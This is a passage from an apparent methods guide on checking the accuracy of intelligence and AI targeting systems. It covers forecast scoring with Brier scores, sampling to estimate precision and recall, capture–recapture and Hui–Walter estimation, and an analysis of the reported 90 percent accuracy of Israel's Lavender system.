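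A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says only a tiny percentage used this framework, and objects that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That may be right, but scoring doesn't require such precision. Analysts can use a coarse scale, and the scores will show whether finer steps improve accuracy. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) suggests that analysts can also express probabilities in words in the published report and record numbers in an internal log.

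### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

*Brier score = average of (f − o)²*

Here *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, so the board member who meant 20 percent would have scored 0.04, and the one who meant 80 percent by the same sentence would have scored 0.64.

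Analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes an event is 80 percent likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so. Rounding up to 100 percent or hedging at 60 percent worsens the expected score to 0.20.

The score reflects two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In an invented example, rockets hit a base on 10 days out of 100, and three systems forecast each day's risk. Systems B and C identify the same 20 riskier days.

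| System | Forecast for 20 riskier days (8 attacks) | Forecast for other 80 days (2 attacks) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| B | 40% | 2.5% | 0.068 |
| C | 90% | 2.5% | 0.118 |

System A is perfectly calibrated and useless for deciding when to take shelter. B is calibrated and also discriminates. C has the same information as B but is so overconfident that it scores worse than A. An evaluator who saw only the scores might scrap C, although correcting its stated probabilities would make it as good as B. The score can be split to reveal this:

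*Brier score = b(1 − b) − discrimination + calibration error*

The first term depends only on the base rate *b* and measures how uncertain the events were. For C the sum is 0.090 − 0.0225 + 0.050.

A calibration check needs many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated system that makes 20 forecasts at 90 percent confidence will get 16 or fewer right about one time in eight, and this bad luck will look like overconfidence. If it makes 200 such forecasts, it will almost never get 160 or fewer right, unless the forecasts all depend on the same few events.

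### Canada: good forecasts, stated too cautiously

The most favourable evidence comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts, but the finished reports left the numbers out.

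The average Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance of the outcomes (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). The forecasts therefore accounted for about 76 percent of the variance in outcomes. Of the forecasts, 94 percent were on the correct side of 50 percent. The main fault was underconfidence, meaning that the analysts gave probabilities closer to 50 percent than the outcomes justified. It was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

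Two subject experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. On the 50 forecasts they both judged, they agreed 90 percent of the time. This is much better than self-grading, but the study was not fully independent of the operator. Mandel writes in Policy Options that Barnes directed the division when their work together began. Barnes also classified the analysts by experience and reviewed the ratings of how hard and how important each forecast was. None of this involved judging the outcomes, but it is a reason to want independent researchers to replicate the result.

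The selection of forecasts matters more:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the main analysis | 1,514 |

About a third of the unconditional forecasts dropped out, mostly because their wording was too vague to assign a probability or determine an outcome. Mandel and Barnes checked whether excluding them made the analysts look more accurate than they were. Including the forecasts with unclear outcomes raised the score to 0.090, and treating vague wording as a 50 percent forecast gave 0.097. Both scores are still good. The first check is lenient, though, because it coded unclear outcomes as 0.5, so no forecast with such an outcome could score worse than 0.25.

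The pair also tested a correction that made the forecasts more extreme, raising 75 percent to 90 and 90 percent to 100. It cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but they measured this on the same forecasts they had used to choose the correction. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records. A correction borrowed from another agency is as arbitrary as the fixed discounts on truck claims in Laos, and this one also treats "very likely" events as certain.

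In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

### The United States: a classified market and a public tournament

American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network from 2010 to 2020. Participants traded options for points. For example, an option might pay one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a given date. If it traded at 0.60, the market's forecast was a 60 percent chance of a test. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, and that these were more accurate than the forecasts in traditional intelligence reports.

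That comparison is less secure than it sounds because the reports expressed their forecasts in words. Researchers posted 99 questions from 41 classified reports on the market and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and write down the probability each one implied. The market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the forecasts inferred from the reports were off by 42. But the analysts' readings differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. A critic who reanalysed the data found that the analysts' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market. Some of the reports' apparent error may therefore have come from converting their words into numbers.

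The market's administrators decided the outcomes, usually from news coverage or at least two independent reports. They did not help write the intelligence reports, but they ran one of the two methods being compared, and they used their own discretion on 28 loosely worded questions. An evaluator repeating the test should have someone with no stake in either method decide the outcomes.

The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also funded a public forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) recounts that the tournament followed a National Academy of Sciences report that called for systematic tracking of analysts' accuracy. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The team trained volunteers in probability, put them in groups, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, whom it called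 superforecasters.

According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years, and the same people tended to do well throughout. The number of events matters more than the number of forecasts, because 750 wrong forecasts about one election reflect only one unexpected result. The events were public, so outsiders could check the scoring, which is seldom possible with a secret system.

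Samotin and colleagues report that the tournament's methods also beat the classified market. Popular accounts turned this into the claim that superforecasters were 30 percent better than analysts with secret information. Oliver, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the underlying study covered 139 questions and drew on a much wider group of the project's volunteers than just the superforecasters. The study is much stronger evidence for a way of combining forecasts than for claims about elite forecasters or the value of secret information.

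Neither method entered regular use, which shows that an agency can have a scored record and still not act on it. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times while it ran. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who knew these programmes, and 60 percent of the answers were about bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of career incentives to use the forecasts.

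### Officials who were far too sure

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reached a much less encouraging result. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, mostly at defence colleges, and collected 63,130 probability judgments. Each official judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

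When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. They had real knowledge, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled its benefit to their scores, as it did for System C. Probability words didn't help, as statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time.

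Before the survey, Friedman gave a randomly chosen group about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier officials had been. That group's average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). This is a notable improvement for two minutes of reading, but the group would still have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question.

Friedman and the Canadian researchers can both be right. His officials answered quickly and alone, on topics someone else had chosen, while the Canadians wrote about their own region and managers reviewed their work. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, although the Canadian forecasts were more cautious on harder questions. Biased marking is an unlikely explanation, because most of Friedman's questions concerned public facts. Neither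 result can serve as the expected accuracy of another office, let alone of a machine.

### How a good score can mislead

The simplest way to improve a Brier score is to answer easier questions. Suppose a system scores 0.25 on 100 hard questions, which is no better than always saying 50 percent. Its operator adds 900 questions like "Will France leave NATO this week?", the system answers each with 1 percent, and none of the events happens. The average score improves to 0.025. Honest forecasts also score differently on different topics. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare predicting coin tosses with predicting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. The best possible score is 0.25 for the coin tosses and about 0.071 for the card.

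To keep easy questions from inflating the system's score, evaluators should score a simple baseline on the same questions. The baseline might use last year's frequency of the event, or assume that nothing changes. It will do as well as the system on the trivial questions, so any difference in score must come from the hard ones. Someone outside the programme, such as the evaluator, should also choose at least some of the questions.

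Vague wording lets a forecaster wait for events that seem to fit the forecast. Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast a forecast that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would likely lose power "soon" with one that gave a deadline of 31 December 2015. Assad fell in December 2024, so the dated forecast was plainly a miss, but someone who had written "soon" could still argue that their forecast had come true.

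Ambiguous outcomes are a greater danger when forecasters mark their own forecasts. Suppose an operator gives each of 100 events an 80 percent chance, and 60 clearly happen, 20 clearly do not, and 20 are arguable. If the operator counts the arguable events as having happened, calibration is perfect and the score is 0.16. If a hostile reviewer counts them as not having happened, the score is 0.28. Friedman and Zeckhauser would allow analysts to record their own outcomes to save labour. That may be acceptable for a tool that helps analysts learn, but it is a poor basis for judging a secret system. Two outsiders should mark the cases without seeing the stated probabilities, and the evaluator should report the score under both readings of any case they cannot settle.

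Scoring forecasts against later events also penalizes warnings that prevent an attack. If a system gives an 80 percent chance of an attack on an embassy, the ambassador closes the building, and nobody attacks, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, the same as a false alarm. Police predictions are distorted in the same way when burglars avoid an area because it is being patrolled. Excusing every warning that someone acted on would be worse, because the operator could then explain away any false alarm that led to action.

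One answer is to forecast under a stated condition, such as "if the embassy stays open as normal", and to score only the cases where the condition held. Those cases may not be typical, since officials are most likely to act on the most alarming warnings. Another is to forecast events that the response would not affect. For a warning that a cell is preparing an attack, the system can give a probability that the police will find explosives at a particular address, and evaluators can still score that forecast after the embassy has closed.

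### Questions that never resolve

Some of the most important judgments have no outcome to score, since nobody may ever learn, for example, whether a foreign leader seriously considered an invasion. One substitute is to score each forecaster against the average of the others' answers. If the others average 30 percent, a forecast of 40 percent scores (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.36. This works tolerably well when the forecasters have separate information and make different mistakes, because their errors then partly cancel in the average.

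The method fails when analysts share an error. Suppose ten analysts read the same forged document, and nine of them say there is a 90 percent chance that a weapons programme exists. The tenth suspects the forgery and says 20 percent. The method gives the tenth analyst the worst score, 0.49, even though only that analyst is right. AI systems are especially prone to this problem because ten copies of one model, or ten products built on it, may repeat the same mistake. Their agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if their errors are independent, and nobody can check that directly for an unresolved question.

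Related questions that do resolve give better evidence. Suppose a system puts an 80 percent chance on a secret enrichment plant. It also judges that satellites would show a new power line by June with a probability of 60 percent if the plant exists and 10 percent if it doesn't. It is then committed to a forecast for the power line:

*0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%*

If the system separately gives the power line 15 percent, its judgments contradict each other. If it gives 50 percent, someone can score that forecast in June. One forecast proves little, but a few dozen across several suspected plants would reveal a system that habitually sees plants where there are none. The assumed link between plant and power line is the weak point, because a missing line may mean that there is no plant or that the builders buried the cable. The evaluator should therefore get the probabilities linking the two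 in writing beforehand and have a separate expert review them.

A quicker check doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Friedman asked half of a group of officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 for 244 of them, so officials leaned towards believing whichever statement they were shown. An evaluator can put both versions to an AI system in separate sessions within an hour. Failing the test shows a clear fault, but the test is easy to pass, because a system that always answers 50 percent would pass it.

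### AI forecasters and public tests

Public forecasting tests now compare AI models with people on the same dated questions. Rankings can change with each new model, so an evaluator should look up the current results rather than rely on a vendor's presentation. Even a current ranking covers only the tested model's performance on public questions. A secret system built on that model may have different instructions, use classified data, and face an adversary who is trying to deceive it.

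Evaluators can learn more by giving the secret system and an ordinary commercial model the same new questions. If the secret system does no better, its classified data are not improving its forecasts, though they may be useful for other purposes. The questions must concern events whose outcomes are still unknown, because a model's training data may already contain the answers to questions about last year's events. An operator who tests on past events can therefore get an excellent score without meaning to cheat.

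### What the forecast log has to contain

Scoring depends on what someone wrote down before the event. This invented entry has the minimum:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Group X will land at least one rocket inside the base between 1 and 31 March |
| Marking rule | Yes if the base's incident log or a satellite image shows an impact by 30 April, otherwise no |
| Forecast | 35%, which the report gave as "unlikely" |
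| Made | 26 February, 14:10, with the versions of the model and its instructions |
| Information used | Reports received up to 25 February |
| Simple rival | 20%, from the past year's monthly rate |
| Importance | High, set on 26 February |
| Revisions | 50% on 9 March |
| Readers and actions | Base commander on 27 February, who added patrols on 2 March |
| Outcome | No impact, as two outside markers decided on 30 April |

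When forecasts are revised, the evaluator should decide in advance which date's forecast counts, or average the score over every day the question was open. Otherwise the operator will choose the forecast from the last day, when the answer is nearly obvious. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the log should include every run, even those staff discarded. It should also include withdrawn forecasts and refusals, because otherwise a system that doesn't answer hard questions will look better than one that does. The independent evaluator should separately prove that nobody altered the entries afterwards.

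Scoring judgments takes a modest amount of work. One American official objected in 1969 that scoring nearly 20 years of national estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. That is about 1,250 a year, which five people could score if each marked one per working day. An AI system may produce that many in an hour, but the evaluator can then mark a random sample.

A system can be well calibrated across the questions it answered and still have failed to raise an important one. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a register of forecasts would show whether an agency had considered a surprising event at all, even as an unlikely one. To check for such omissions, someone outside the programme should list the year's major events without looking at the log, then search the log for each of them.

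## Estimating error rates from independent samples

Unlike forecasts, many outputs of a secret system are never proved right or wrong by later events. If software marks a man as a member of an armed group, for example, somebody has to investigate whether he is one. Investigations are slow, so an evaluator can complete only some of them. The fifth step is to pick those cases at random, from both the people the system flagged and those it passed over, and to estimate the error rates from what reviewers find.

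### Two samples from one screening system

In a hypothetical example, a system screens 100,000 people for membership of an armed group and flags 1,000 of them. Its operator reports 90 percent precision. The evaluator draws 200 of the flagged people at random, and reviewers who don't work for the operator confirm 140 as members. The estimated precision is therefore 70 percent, which means about 700 of the 1,000 flags are right.

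The gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in about 95 samples out of 100, runs from 63 to 76 percent. If the operator's figure were right, the reviewers should have confirmed about 180 of the 200 people. Either the operator and the reviewers are using different rules or one of them is making mistakes. The quickest way to find out is to get the operator's verdicts on the same 200 people and go through the disagreements one by one.

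The evaluator also draws 2,000 of the 99,000 people the system did not flag. The reviewers find 10 members among them, or 0.5 percent, which implies that the system missed about 495 members in all.

| | Members | Not members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,195 | 98,805 | 100,000 |

Recall is therefore 700 of 1,195, or about 59 percent. This estimate is much less certain than the one for precision, because it depends on only ten members found in the second sample. Another random sample of 2,000 could easily have included 6 members or 15. The 95 percent interval for the number of missed members runs from about 240 to 910, so chance in the second sample alone allows a recall from 43 to 75 percent. Including the extremes of the flagged sample widens that range only to 41 to 76 percent, so reviewing more flags would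 barely narrow it.

### Why the unflagged sample is expensive

Reviewers find a member in seven of every ten flagged files but in only one of every 200 unflagged ones. At two hours a file, reviewing the sample of 2,000 unflagged files takes 4,000 hours, more than two years of one person's work. A sample four times as large would contain about 40 members and narrow the range for recall to between 51 and 66 percent.

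Operators sometimes offer a small sample of unflagged people in which reviewers found no members. If reviewers check 200 unflagged people and find no members, 1.5 percent of all unflagged people could still be members, since a rate that high would produce the same result about one time in 20. In this example, that rate would mean nearly 1,500 missed members and a recall of 32 percent.

The system's own scores can reduce the number of files reviewers need to check. Suppose 395 of the 495 missed members are among the 5,000 people who scored just below the threshold. If reviewers sample 600 files from that group and 1,400 from the other 94,000, their estimate of missed members is about as precise as one from 5,000 files drawn at random. The evaluator should refuse an offer to check only the group just below the threshold, because that would miss members with much lower scores. For example, a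 member who owns no phone may score close to zero because the system has no data on him.

A fair objection is that the sample requires investigating thousands of people nobody suspects. Reviewers can limit the intrusion by using only data the agency already holds and deleting their notes afterwards. If the agency considers even that unacceptable, it has to accept that it doesn't know its system's recall and stop quoting a figure for it.

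### Verification bias

Pooling the two samples without adjustment gives a very different answer, an apparent recall of 93 percent, because the system had flagged 140 of the 150 members the reviewers confirmed. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when reviewers check mainly the cases a system flagged. Here they examined one in five flagged people but only about one in fifty of the rest, so the pooled results underrepresent the members the system missed.

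The correction is to weight each reviewed file by the number of people it represents. Each flagged file represents 5 people (1,000 / 200) and each unflagged file represents 49.5 (99,000 / 2,000). That gives 140 × 5 = 700 members found and 10 × 49.5 = 495 missed, so recall returns to 59 percent.

The correction works only if the evaluator knows each person's chance of review. In a working agency, investigators review the people the system flags and a few others who came to notice through a tip-off or an arrest, and nobody can say how many people each of those others represents. The bias grows if investigators use the system's flags to choose where to look, as can happen with police patrols. An evaluator given a high recall figure should ask how many unflagged people have been examined and who chose them.

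### Blind review and reviewers who disagree

Reviewers who know that the system flagged a person may lean toward agreeing with the flag when the evidence is unclear. The evaluator should therefore shuffle all 2,200 files and remove the scores and flags. Later material can still reveal the flag, because an agency usually starts watching the people it flags, and their files grow. Ending every file at the date of the system's decision prevents this but discards some of the best evidence, such as a membership roll captured a year later. Such a roll is safe to use if the reviewers can search it for all 2,200 people.

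Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and in the unflagged sample a small error rate can greatly inflate the estimate of how many members the system missed. If reviewers wrongly confirm 0.5 percent of non-members, they will report about 10 members in 2,000 files even when the system has missed nobody. A second team should re-examine every member found in that sample.

If someone has measured the reviewers' error rates, for example by giving them files with known answers, the evaluator can adjust for them:

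*true share = (confirmed share − f) / (d − f)*

Here *d* is the share of true members whom reviewers confirm, and *f* is the share of non-members whom they wrongly confirm. If *d* is 90 percent and *f* is 0.2 percent, the estimated number of members rises from 700 to 777 in the flagged group and falls from 495 to 331 in the unflagged group. Estimated recall rises from 59 to 70 percent.

Two reviewers should judge each file separately, and the evaluator should publish how often they disagree. Suppose both confirm 125 of the 200 flagged people, only one confirms another 30, and a third reviewer accepts 15 of those 30. The total confirmed is again 140, but precision could be as low as 62.5 percent if the evaluator rejects all 30 disputed files, or as high as 77.5 percent if it accepts them all.

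The overall agreement rate in the unflagged sample does not show whether reviewers agree on who is a member, because nearly all the files are easy to rule out. If one reviewer identifies 12 people as members and the other identifies 11, with 8 in common, they agree on 99.65 percent of the files but on only 8 of the 15 people either of them identified. Estimated recall is 64 percent if only those 8 are counted as members and 49 percent if all 15 are.

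### Two sources and no answer key

When no reviewer can settle the cases and the evaluator has only several imperfect sources, the evaluator can estimate the number of targets with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose satellite analysts confirm 60 missile launchers and human informants confirm 50, with 30 on both lists. The informants found 30 of the analysts' 60, or half. If they find half of all launchers, their 50 must be half of 100:

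*total = first list × second list / overlap = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100*

The two lists contain 80 different launchers, so about 20 are on neither. The first source's recall is 60 percent and the second's is 50 percent, and calculating these figures doesn't require a full list of launchers.

The calculation assumes that the sources err independently, meaning that a launcher the analysts miss is no harder than any other for the informants to find. If another 100 launchers sit in tunnels that neither source can see into, the two lists don't change, but the true total is 200. Shared blind spots always make the estimated total too low and each source's estimated recall too high. The opposite happens if the sources divide the work, with the analysts mostly covering the north and the informants mostly covering the south. The overlap might then be only 10, and the formula would give a total of 300.

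Clerical errors also affect the estimate. If staff fail to match 10 of the 30 shared launchers because the two lists name them differently, the estimate rises to 150. If each list contains 10 decoys that are not on the other, the lists have only 50 and 40 real launchers, and the estimate should be 67.

An evaluator who doubts the independence can vary it openly. For these lists:

*total = 80 + 20θ*

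where θ is the odds ratio, the number of times higher the odds are that one source finds a launcher when the other has found it. Independence is θ = 1, which gives 100. If people who know the terrain think θ lies between 1 and 4, the total lies between 100 and 160. The lists cannot reveal θ, so the evaluator should get that judgment, and the reasons for it, before anyone sees the result.

### The Hui–Walter method

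Capture–recapture assumes that everything on both lists is real. A method that the statisticians S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter published in 1980 drops this assumption and estimates false alarms as well as misses. It needs two imperfect tests and two populations in which true positives are not equally common.

In this hypothetical case, one program analyzes images and another analyzes radio intercepts. Each labels 1,000 buildings in two districts as arms stores or not, and nobody knows which labels are correct.

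| District | Both flag | Images only | Radio only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 227 | 153 | 83 | 537 |
| South | 116 | 124 | 64 | 696 |

There are six unknowns: the share of arms stores in each district, and the recall and false-alarm rate of each program. Each row supplies three separate numbers, since the fourth follows from the total, so there are six equations. One of them is:

*share that both flag = p r₁ r₂ + (1 − p) f₁ f₂*

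Here *p* is the district's share of stores, *r₁* and *r₂* are the programs' recalls, and *f₁* and *f₂* are their false-alarm rates. Software normally solves the set, but this case works by hand:

1. The image program flags 38 percent of buildings in North and 24 percent in South, a gap of 0.14. The radio program flags 31 and 18 percent, a gap of 0.13. Multiplied together, the gaps make 0.0182.
2. If the two programs' flags were unrelated, both would flag 0.38 × 0.31 = 11.78 percent of the buildings in North. They both flag 22.7 percent, an excess of 0.1092. In South the excess is 0.0728.
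3. Under the method's assumptions, the excess divided by 0.0182 equals *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *d* is the difference between the two districts' shares of stores. The result is 6 in North and 4 in South.
4. Shares of 40 percent in North and 20 percent in South fit both numbers. So do 60 and 80 percent, but only if both programs flag ordinary buildings more often than arms stores, which the evaluator can normally rule out.
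5. A 20-point difference in stores therefore goes with a 14-point difference in the image program's flags, so it flags stores 70 points more often than other buildings. To flag 38 percent of North, it must have a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The same steps give the radio program 70 and 5 percent.

The method assumes that the districts have different shares of stores. If the shares were equal, step 3 would divide by zero, and if they were nearly equal, a few buildings more or fewer would change the answer greatly. The method also assumes that each program has the same error rates in both districts, which is doubtful if North is a dense city and South is farmland. Finally, it assumes that the two programs' mistakes are unrelated, both among true stores and among other buildings.

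That last assumption is the most dangerous. Suppose that 100 of the 537 buildings in North that neither program flagged, and 50 of the 696 in South, hide arms in deep cellars. The table doesn't change, so the method still estimates the image program's recall at 80 percent, when its true recall is 64 percent. The evaluator usually can't detect this error from the model's fit, because six unknowns can usually match six numbers exactly. A third district adds three numbers and only one unknown, which lets the evaluator check the model, but the check can still miss a blind spot common to all the districts.

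Images and radio intercepts are at least different kinds of evidence. If two language models read the same informant's report, Hui–Walter would overestimate the accuracy of both.

### Stating bounds

When an assumption is doubtful, the evaluator should show how much of the answer depends on it. For the screening system, with the 700 true flags taken as settled, the ranges are:

| What the evaluator relies on | Possible recall |
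|---|---|
| The flagged sample alone | 0.7–100% |
| The flagged sample, and an outside limit of 2,000 members in the population | 35–100% |
| Both samples, with every review correct | 43–75% |
| Both samples, with the disputed unflagged files counted either way | 36–80% |

The top row describes most operators who report only a precision figure. The second row shows that an outside total, such as North Vietnam's truck imports, can set a lower bound on recall without any review of unflagged files. If a decision would be the same at 36 percent as at 80 percent, the evaluator can stop there. Otherwise, as the last row shows, the next step is to review more unflagged files and write a clearer rule for disputed ones.

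The same approach works for the Hui–Walter method. If engineers think North could hold at most 100 hidden cellars, the image program's recall there is between 64 and 80 percent.

### Lavender's 90 percent

The best-known accuracy figure from a real targeting system comes from a sample of this kind. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, describes software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people. According to these sources, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found Lavender 90 percent accurate. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists.

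Checking a random sample by hand is more than many operators do. The sample was also large enough that its size is not the problem. If 270 of 300 people passed, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 86 to 93 percent.

The checkers belonged to the intelligence organisation that wanted the targets. If the sample contained only people the system had marked, they also could not have been blind to its verdicts. The investigation does not describe what evidence they used or how they settled doubtful cases. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes.

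The 90 percent figure measured "affiliation with Hamas", a vague category because Hamas governed Gaza and employed its police and civil defence workers. +972 Magazine switches to a narrower definition when it infers that the other 10 percent did not belong to the military wing, since some of the 90 percent may not have belonged to it either. If one in five of the people confirmed as affiliated were police officers or civil defence workers, precision for fighters would have been 72 percent. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". A checker who used the label that loosely would have marked the system correct when it flagged a civil defence worker.

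In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software learns from a few confirmed militants and many people whose status is unknown. Without confirmed civilians in the data, developers cannot measure the false-alarm rate directly, so an independent sample matters even more.

The figure also applied only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition included police and civil defence staff. If 90 percent of the first 20,000 people were marked correctly but only 60 percent of the next 17,000 were, precision over the whole list would be 76 percent, while the estimate from the original sample would still be about 90 percent.

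Nobody is reported to have sampled the people Lavender left unmarked, so the 90 percent figure does not measure recall. It also did not cover the strikes. The same officer said most mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, which could happen after a correct identification. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers, that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house.

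### The military's reply

In its reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify operatives or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. In September 2026, after the documentary, the IDF said that only people select and approve strikes, and that nobody could verify the identity of the film's witnesses. In October it added that the witnesses had usually seen only the early intelligence stages of a longer process, as Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

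The anonymous witnesses in the 2024 investigation can be wrong, and they don't fully agree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks into the war and the largest expansion came some weeks after that. If analysts really did examine every name, Lavender's precision is only that of a first filter, and the list they approved could be much more accurate.

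But the military's description of its directives isn't evidence that analysts followed them. The sources described a check of about 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man. Neither the reply to the Guardian nor the September statement gives an accuracy figure for Lavender or for the final list. Someone with access could quickly test the two accounts by counting how many names analysts rejected. If a tenth of the names were wrong, analysts who examined them properly should have rejected about 100 in every 1,000. If they rejected almost nobody except women, the sources' account is right.

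### What the casualty data can and cannot test

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* published figures from a classified Israeli register of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the two groups' military wings. As of May that year, the register listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had then recorded about 53,000 deaths. The civilian share depends heavily on which count of fighters one accepts:

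| Fighters killed | Basis | Civilian share of 53,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Named, death certain | 86% |
| 8,900 | Named, death certain or probable | 83% |
| 17,000 | Southern Command's estimate without names, late 2024 | 68% |
| 20,000 | Chief of staff's speech, January 2025 | 62% |

The two larger counts predate the total, so their percentages are slightly too high. They are also weaker evidence because, according to an official security source, early counts relied on commanders' reports of how many people they had killed. Similar claims were too high in earlier air campaigns. The named count is too low because it omits fighters whom nobody could identify and those who belonged to neither group. The ministry's total probably omits many of the dead as well.

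The military's first reply to +972 Magazine did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later it called the figures incorrect, without giving others. In September, The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported an even higher civilian share for the period since March, using data from the conflict monitor ACLED. The total number of deaths is now less contested than the number of fighters among them. Reuters (2026) relayed Israeli media reports that the military accepted a figure of about 70,000, although The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* quoted a spokesman as saying such reports "do not reflect official data".

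None of this measures Lavender's precision. If every marked man was a fighter and each strike killed him and five civilian relatives, the list would be 100 percent accurate and 83 percent of the dead would be civilians. The deaths also include people killed by ground troops and in strikes unrelated to Lavender. The 83 percent therefore doesn't refute the 90 percent accuracy figure, and strikes could have killed mostly civilians even if that figure is right.

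The register would be more useful as a second list. Sources said it drew on the groups' own captured documents, a different kind of evidence from phone records, unless the same documents also trained Lavender. If 90 percent of the 37,000 marked people were members, those 33,300 people would make up at most 70 percent of the names in the register. This ceiling is rough because the two lists date from different years, and people joined and left in between. Matching the lists by name would show what share of registered members Lavender had marked, which would be a much better estimate of its recall. The marked people missing from the register would be the first to investigate.

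## Testing with known answers and red teams

The sixth step is to create cases whose answers the evaluator knows in advance and the operator does not. Reviewers who examine a random sample have to work out the truth afterwards, and they can get it wrong. An evaluator who parks a real launcher under some trees and an inflatable one beside it already knows which is real. But planted cases cover only what the evaluator thought of, while a random sample comes from the system's actual work.

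Evaluators can choose among four designs. One uses a red team, a group assigned to make the system fail, as an adversary would.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test range with real and decoy targets | Recall and false alarms under conditions the evaluator sets | Land, vehicles, aircraft and crews |
| Covert test in live operations | Whether the whole system, including its staff, catches a planted case | Unfamiliar testers and safety precautions |
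| Known cases inserted into the ordinary workload | How often staff or software catch the kinds of case inserted | Realistic cases, and a way to withdraw each one before anyone acts on it |
| Red team | Whether a failure exists and how much effort it takes to find | Skilled people's time, with no natural end |

### Test ranges

Suppose an evaluator sets out 60 real launchers and 60 decoys, and the system flags 54 of the launchers and 18 of the decoys. Its recall is 90 percent and its false-alarm rate is 30 percent. Its precision is 75 percent with this equal mix but would be 43 percent against an enemy with 100 launchers and 400 decoys. The evaluator should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculate precision for several plausible mixes.

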